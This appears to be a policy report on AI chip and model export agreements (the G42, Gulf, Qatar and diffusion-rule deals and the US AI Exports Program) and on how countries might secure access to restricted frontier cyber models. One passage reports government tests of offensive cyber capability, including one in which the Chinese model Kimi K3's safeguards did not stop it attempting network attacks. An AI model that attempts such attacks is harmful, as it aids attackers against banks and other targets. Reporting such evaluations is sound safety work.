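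The suppliers also differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this debate, lists the large role of non-state actors among the common criticisms of the analogy. Companies sell reactors too, but under agreements between governments that commonly last 30 years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the sites. An AI developer's contract can't give a neutral inspector like the IAEA a legal right to enter a foreign site, and it can't stop the developer's own government from cutting the customer off. The review finds several proposals to combine functions from different institutions instead of copying the whole IAEA. For hosted models, that could mean a neutral body counts the chips and inspects the building, while encryption and limits on outgoing data protect the weights.

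## Agreements that exchange security commitments for AI supply

Since 2024 the US government has approved large sales of AI chips to a few countries in return for security commitments. These agreements resemble the nuclear bargain but mostly cover chips, so a country can meet every condition and still lack the model it wanted to run on them.

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose links to Chinese suppliers had worried US officials. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud and to remove Chinese equipment. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The companies also signed a binding security assurance agreement worked out with the US and Emirati governments.

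Smith told Reuters the following month that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on courts in the UAE. Few AI agreements have such a clear consequence for a breach. But the companies did not publish the text, so outsiders can't tell what would count as one. Microsoft seems to be mainly responsible for checking G42's compliance, though it also profits from the partnership. The Commerce Department has separate leverage over both companies because it licenses the chip exports.

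By November 2025 Microsoft had installed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. It said it was using the installed chips to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. The weights of the newest models may still be stored outside the country. Microsoft sold Claude Haiku 4.5 in the UAE, for example, but hosted it in the United States and Sweden.

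### Validated data centres and the diffusion rule

In autumn 2024 the Commerce Department let data centres apply for validated end-user status, which had already allowed approved factories in China to receive orders without a separate licence for each one. Applicants had to disclose their owners and customers, describe their physical and computer security, and admit American inspectors.

The department had apparently approved nobody by January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration made the idea part of a worldwide system, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under American arms embargoes got almost none, and all other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than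 10²⁶ computing operations, under export control for the first time.

For the middle group, the rule set out what better assurances would earn, measured in chips like Nvidia's H100:

| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Approximate limit |
|---|---|
| Anyone placing a small order | 1,700 chips, outside the country's cap |
| All ordinary buyers together | 50,000 chips through 2027 |
| The same buyers, if their government signed a security agreement with the US | 100,000 chips |
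| A company with national validated status | 320,000 chips through 2027 |
| An American or allied company with universal validated status | 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one country |

No government has come closer to publishing how much AI supply each security assurance would earn. A data-centre company in Poland could see that meeting the security standard would give it access to far more supply than its country's entire ordinary cap. But Poland was in the middle tier despite being in NATO, and allies in that position objected strongly.

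The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, just before its main obligations took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the regulations in November 2026 and noted that nobody had ever enforced them. So the rule provides no evidence about how many countries would have met the standard.

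### The Gulf agreements

The new administration negotiated with one country at a time instead. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE promised to align its national security rules with America's and to prevent diversion. It also made a promise unrelated to diversion, to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the UAE accepted limits on its cooperation with China.

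The chips came more slowly than the announcements suggested. Reuters had reported a plan to let the UAE import 500,000 a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, and the department was to monitor them.

Nagraj reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* (December 2026) that the first two buildings were complete, with 200 megawatts of capacity. That is 4% of the planned campus. The buildings belong to Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster planned with OpenAI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that 100,000 chips need about 130 to 180 megawatts, so the buildings could power roughly 110,000 to 150,000 chips if G42 and its partners have licences for that many. Another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, had deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips by August,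 according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026).

The rest of the campus may look quite different. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Iran named the campus as a target and that the UAE is now replacing the single site with smaller, hardened ones. Rules about customers and remote access don't protect against missiles. A strike wouldn't necessarily leak a model's weights, but it could interrupt service and leave damaged machines unguarded.

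Qatar signed the newest agreement on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 for data centres that American companies run there. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for "AI".) The conditions cover physical access, remote access and customer checks, and the department's export control bureau will monitor them. The announcement describes the terms as similar to those of earlier Gulf deals, but it doesn't give the standards or mention access to models.

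Rules have meanwhile tightened for countries without such a deal. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers diversion unusually likely. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if they file reports. A data centre anywhere in the world also needs a licence if it rents significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries, with an exception for uses such as shopping recommendations. This addresses remote renting, which chip tracking can't detect. Washington imposed the rule without first asking for public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so Brazil had no formal chance to offer better checks before it lost its easier access.

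### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program promotes packages rather than chips alone. Groups of companies offer packages with five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security, and applications for a field such as health or finance. American diplomats then present the approved packages to foreign buyers.

Most of the conditions apply to the sellers. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), no member, subcontractor or local partner of a consortium may be based in a "country of concern" or under its control. Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. An open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) can qualify through an American company that deploys and supports it, unless its developer is from a country of concern. The consortium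 must also describe its security measures and name the American or comparable cybersecurity standards that those measures meet.

The Commerce Department reviews these claims with three other departments and the White House science office. An approved package may get diplomatic support, faster review of export licences and help finding federal finance, but the terms guarantee none of these. A foreign buyer that chooses an approved package may still have to wait for a chip licence or fail to get one.

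The programme received 78 applications by the end of June 2026, three times as many as officials had expected (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Officials also warned that they were short of staff. The department had aimed to decide within 60 days of finding a proposal complete, but it named its first 33 packages only in mid-November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A second phase, for single deals that don't need all five layers, opened for applications on 30 November.

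Each of the first 33 packages must include models, so the programme is the only one of these arrangements that bundles models with chips as a rule. These need not be frontier models. Salesforce's package, for example, uses its own xGen models along with those of other companies. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. A package of products that a country could already buy adds little to that country's access.

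### Did the chips bring frontier models?

The Gulf states have good access to ordinary frontier models, but mostly through separate commercial deals. OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Humain and xAI announced plans to deploy xAI's Grok across Saudi Arabia when the Saudi chip approval came through.

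There is no sign that the chip agreements helped countries get access to restricted models. The partial list of countries that joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in June 2026 includes New Zealand, which has no such agreement, but not the UAE or Saudi Arabia. That month's order against foreign access also made no exception for the Gulf. A country that wants a restricted cyber model should negotiate for it directly, because a chip deal may not lead to access.

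### Proposals for assured access

On 17 June 2026, five days after that order, Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, held a workshop on what other countries want from AI. The resulting memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, suggests that many countries could meet most of their needs with "good enough" models but would still want the best models for a few purposes. The United States could offer them assured access to the best models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. The memo does not settle the terms, including how to keep the promise credible from one administration to the next.

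Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, gives a fuller design. A government would sign a framework agreement with a developer, and the country's companies would then buy service under its guarantees. Leicht considers ordinary API contracts too volatile for this purpose, since young companies keep changing their prices and products. The framework would have to deal with three risks that need different protection:

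| Risk | How it could happen | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Worse terms | Prices rise, or the developer offers a weaker version | Data centres and software that work with several developers' models |
| Reduced supply | The developer moves scarce chips to training or to customers at home | Several suppliers in several countries, and some computing power at home |
| A complete cut-off | The developer or its government ends access | A secure domestic site for essential work, and a weaker developer in an allied country as a fallback |

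Leicht admits that no contract removes all of the risk. A country can't stockpile frontier AI service the way the fuel bank in Kazakhstan stores uranium. It can store a copy of an open-weight model, but that copy will gradually fall behind frontier models.

Leicht also explains how a host that trades cheap electricity for guaranteed access could enforce the bargain. If the American company that owned the data centre broke the contract, the host could turn off the power. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion, so turning off even a 100-megawatt site would leave about $4 billion of equipment idle. If Washington ordered the company to cut off the host's access, the owners would therefore have a strong financial reason to lobby against the order.

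This threat has weaknesses, since a host that carried it out would also lose the site's computing power, and other investors would take note. The workshop memo makes a similar point about leverage in general, that a country may be able to use it only once before suppliers move elsewhere. The threat is also in tension with security, because developers worry about keeping weights in a building that the host can hold to ransom. The two sides could reduce that tension by using the site for older models, while the developer serves the newest one from its home country.

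### Objections to these bargains

Many governments doubt that American promises will last. The diffusion rule survived four months, and the June order cut off allies overnight. The workshop memo reports that other countries often don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because Washington could deny it the American one. They want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. These would help, especially in an agreement between governments that a new administration couldn't quietly drop. But only a fallback that works without American permission would really protect a country from a sudden emergency order.

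Another objection is that many countries have little to offer. According to the memo, a bargain is most viable with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Even that may not be enough, since Brazil was still put on the November list. Smaller countries could negotiate together, as Woodward and Rogoyski suggest, and charities have begun brokering agreements between American developers and poorer countries for particular uses. A small country also has a better chance if it asks for access for one agency rather than a national supply, and Anthropic's application tiers do not require applicants to have energy resources.

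Existing agreements also serve commercial and political aims. The UAE agreed to pay for American data centres. The announcement of Qatar's chip deal refers to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion. The exports programme presumes that a package meets its American-content test if at least 51% of the hardware's value is American. One argument for such terms is that a supplier with money at stake has a reason to keep supplying. Some commercial conditions also improve security, since an American operator has to obey American export law. But better security can't satisfy a demand for investment, so a buyer should ask for security conditions to be listed separately from commercial and political ones. It would then know which conditions it could meet with better locks and audits.

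The memo also finds that governments in poorer countries worry more about lost jobs and dependence than about catastrophic misuse. They may see security conditions as one more way for rich countries to keep control. The conditions would probably be easier to justify to these governments as protection for their own banks and hospitals against cyberattack than as a way to prevent a global disaster.

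Finally, a guarantee doesn't create any computing power. A developer short of chips can honour a promise of "access" with long queues and tight limits, so a contract has to specify how much work the model will do each day. Leicht's main answer is to build more data centres. Scarcity matters much less for narrow uses. Suppose a bank's software has 10 million lines of code at about 10 tokens each. Reading all of it once with Mythos 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens, would cost

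10,000,000 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000 × $8 = $800

Fifty readings would cost $40,000, plus the cost of the model's answers. The main obstacle to supplying a country's bank regulator is trust, rather than the chips and power that limit supply to its whole economy.

### Open-weight and Chinese alternatives

If American developers refuse a customer, it can go elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards unmonitored channels. Its evidence includes chip smuggling, the spread of tools for running models on home computers, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is weak evidence here, since an employee ignoring company policy is quite different from a country choosing a supplier. But the basic argument is sound, because no developer can monitor a downloaded model.

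How attractive the alternative is depends on how good it is. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with the leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control in 41 tasks involving flaws in browser software | 0 | About 20 |
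| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models. K3 was clearly less capable than they were but already useful, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Refusing to serve a bank in Peru therefore leaves the bank with a weaker tool for defence, while criminals can download K3 without permission.

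That is a good reason to supply customers who would pass the checks, but not to drop the checks, because the gap in the table is also what an attacker would gain from a restricted American model.

Open models also bring expense and political risk. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 AI chips. In July, the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, which could affect American cloud companies that host them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough chips to run them.

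Beijing may also restrict supply. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and would simplify licences for later releases. Until China adopts a final list, exporters have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

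A foreign company could therefore keep using a Chinese model through an API, or keep running one it had already downloaded. It might need the Chinese government's permission if it wanted a Chinese developer to install a restricted model in the company's own data centre. In June, by contrast, the United States restricted even API access. The Chinese draft is more convenient for customers willing to send data to China, though a bank's regulator would probably object to the bank doing so.

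### A bank regulator applies for a cyber model

Suppose the bank regulator of a country like Chile wants to use Mythos 5.2 to test the country's interbank payment system. Anthropic's Specialized Access tier covers this work, so the US government would help review the application.

The regulator should first decide whether the model has to run inside the country. If it can use the API, it needs no local host, no chip licence and no inspection of a data centre. If national law requires local processing, a large cloud company would have to run the model there, since Anthropic doesn't let customers host it. These are the things that each party would have to show:

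| Party | What it would have to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | It is a real public body with authority to test the payment system | Confirmation from the finance ministry, and written permission from the system's operator with dates and limits |
| Regulator | Only suitable staff can use the model | Named users, background checks, hardware keys, and computers with restricted internet access |
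| Regulator | It will handle the results safely | A plan for who learns of each flaw and how soon the banks must fix it |
| Local host, if any | The weights are protected | Hosting attestation, limits on outgoing data, and inspections |
| Local host, if any | The chips are where they should be, and no blocked company controls the host or rents large amounts of its computing power | Location checks, ownership records and customer audits |
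| Host government, if the model runs locally | It will not seize the machines or compel staff to help it | A written agreement with the US government |
| Anthropic, to the US government | It has checked the regulator and can detect misuse | The application file, test results for the safeguards, and a contact for urgent alarms |
| Anthropic, to the regulator | It deletes logs on time and limits who reads them | A report from an independent assessor |
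| Anthropic, to the regulator | It will not withdraw service without a good reason | Contract terms on notice, capacity and a replacement model |

The regulator's own part takes fairly few resources, and it could start by applying for the lowest tier, Defense Access. After a few months of careful use, it would have a record to show when it applied for the higher tier.

Local hosting would add most of the difficulty, because the host would need guards, inspectors and probably a treaty, all to serve one agency. The number of users wouldn't be a problem, since even RAND's strict limit on outgoing data would allow far more people than the agency's testers. The regulator would do better to ask its parliament for a narrow exception to the local-processing law.

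The logs are likely to be the hardest issue, because an American company would hold a record of weaknesses in a national payment system. The regulator could test a copy of the system without customer data and have the banks fix serious flaws before the next round of tests. It could also ask that Anthropic's staff open a log only after an alarm and with someone from the regulator present.

If the US government refused the application, the regulator might still get much of the benefit. An approved security firm could run the tests for it. The regulator could also run Kimi K3 on its own chips to look for simpler flaws, and practise switching to that model before it has to.
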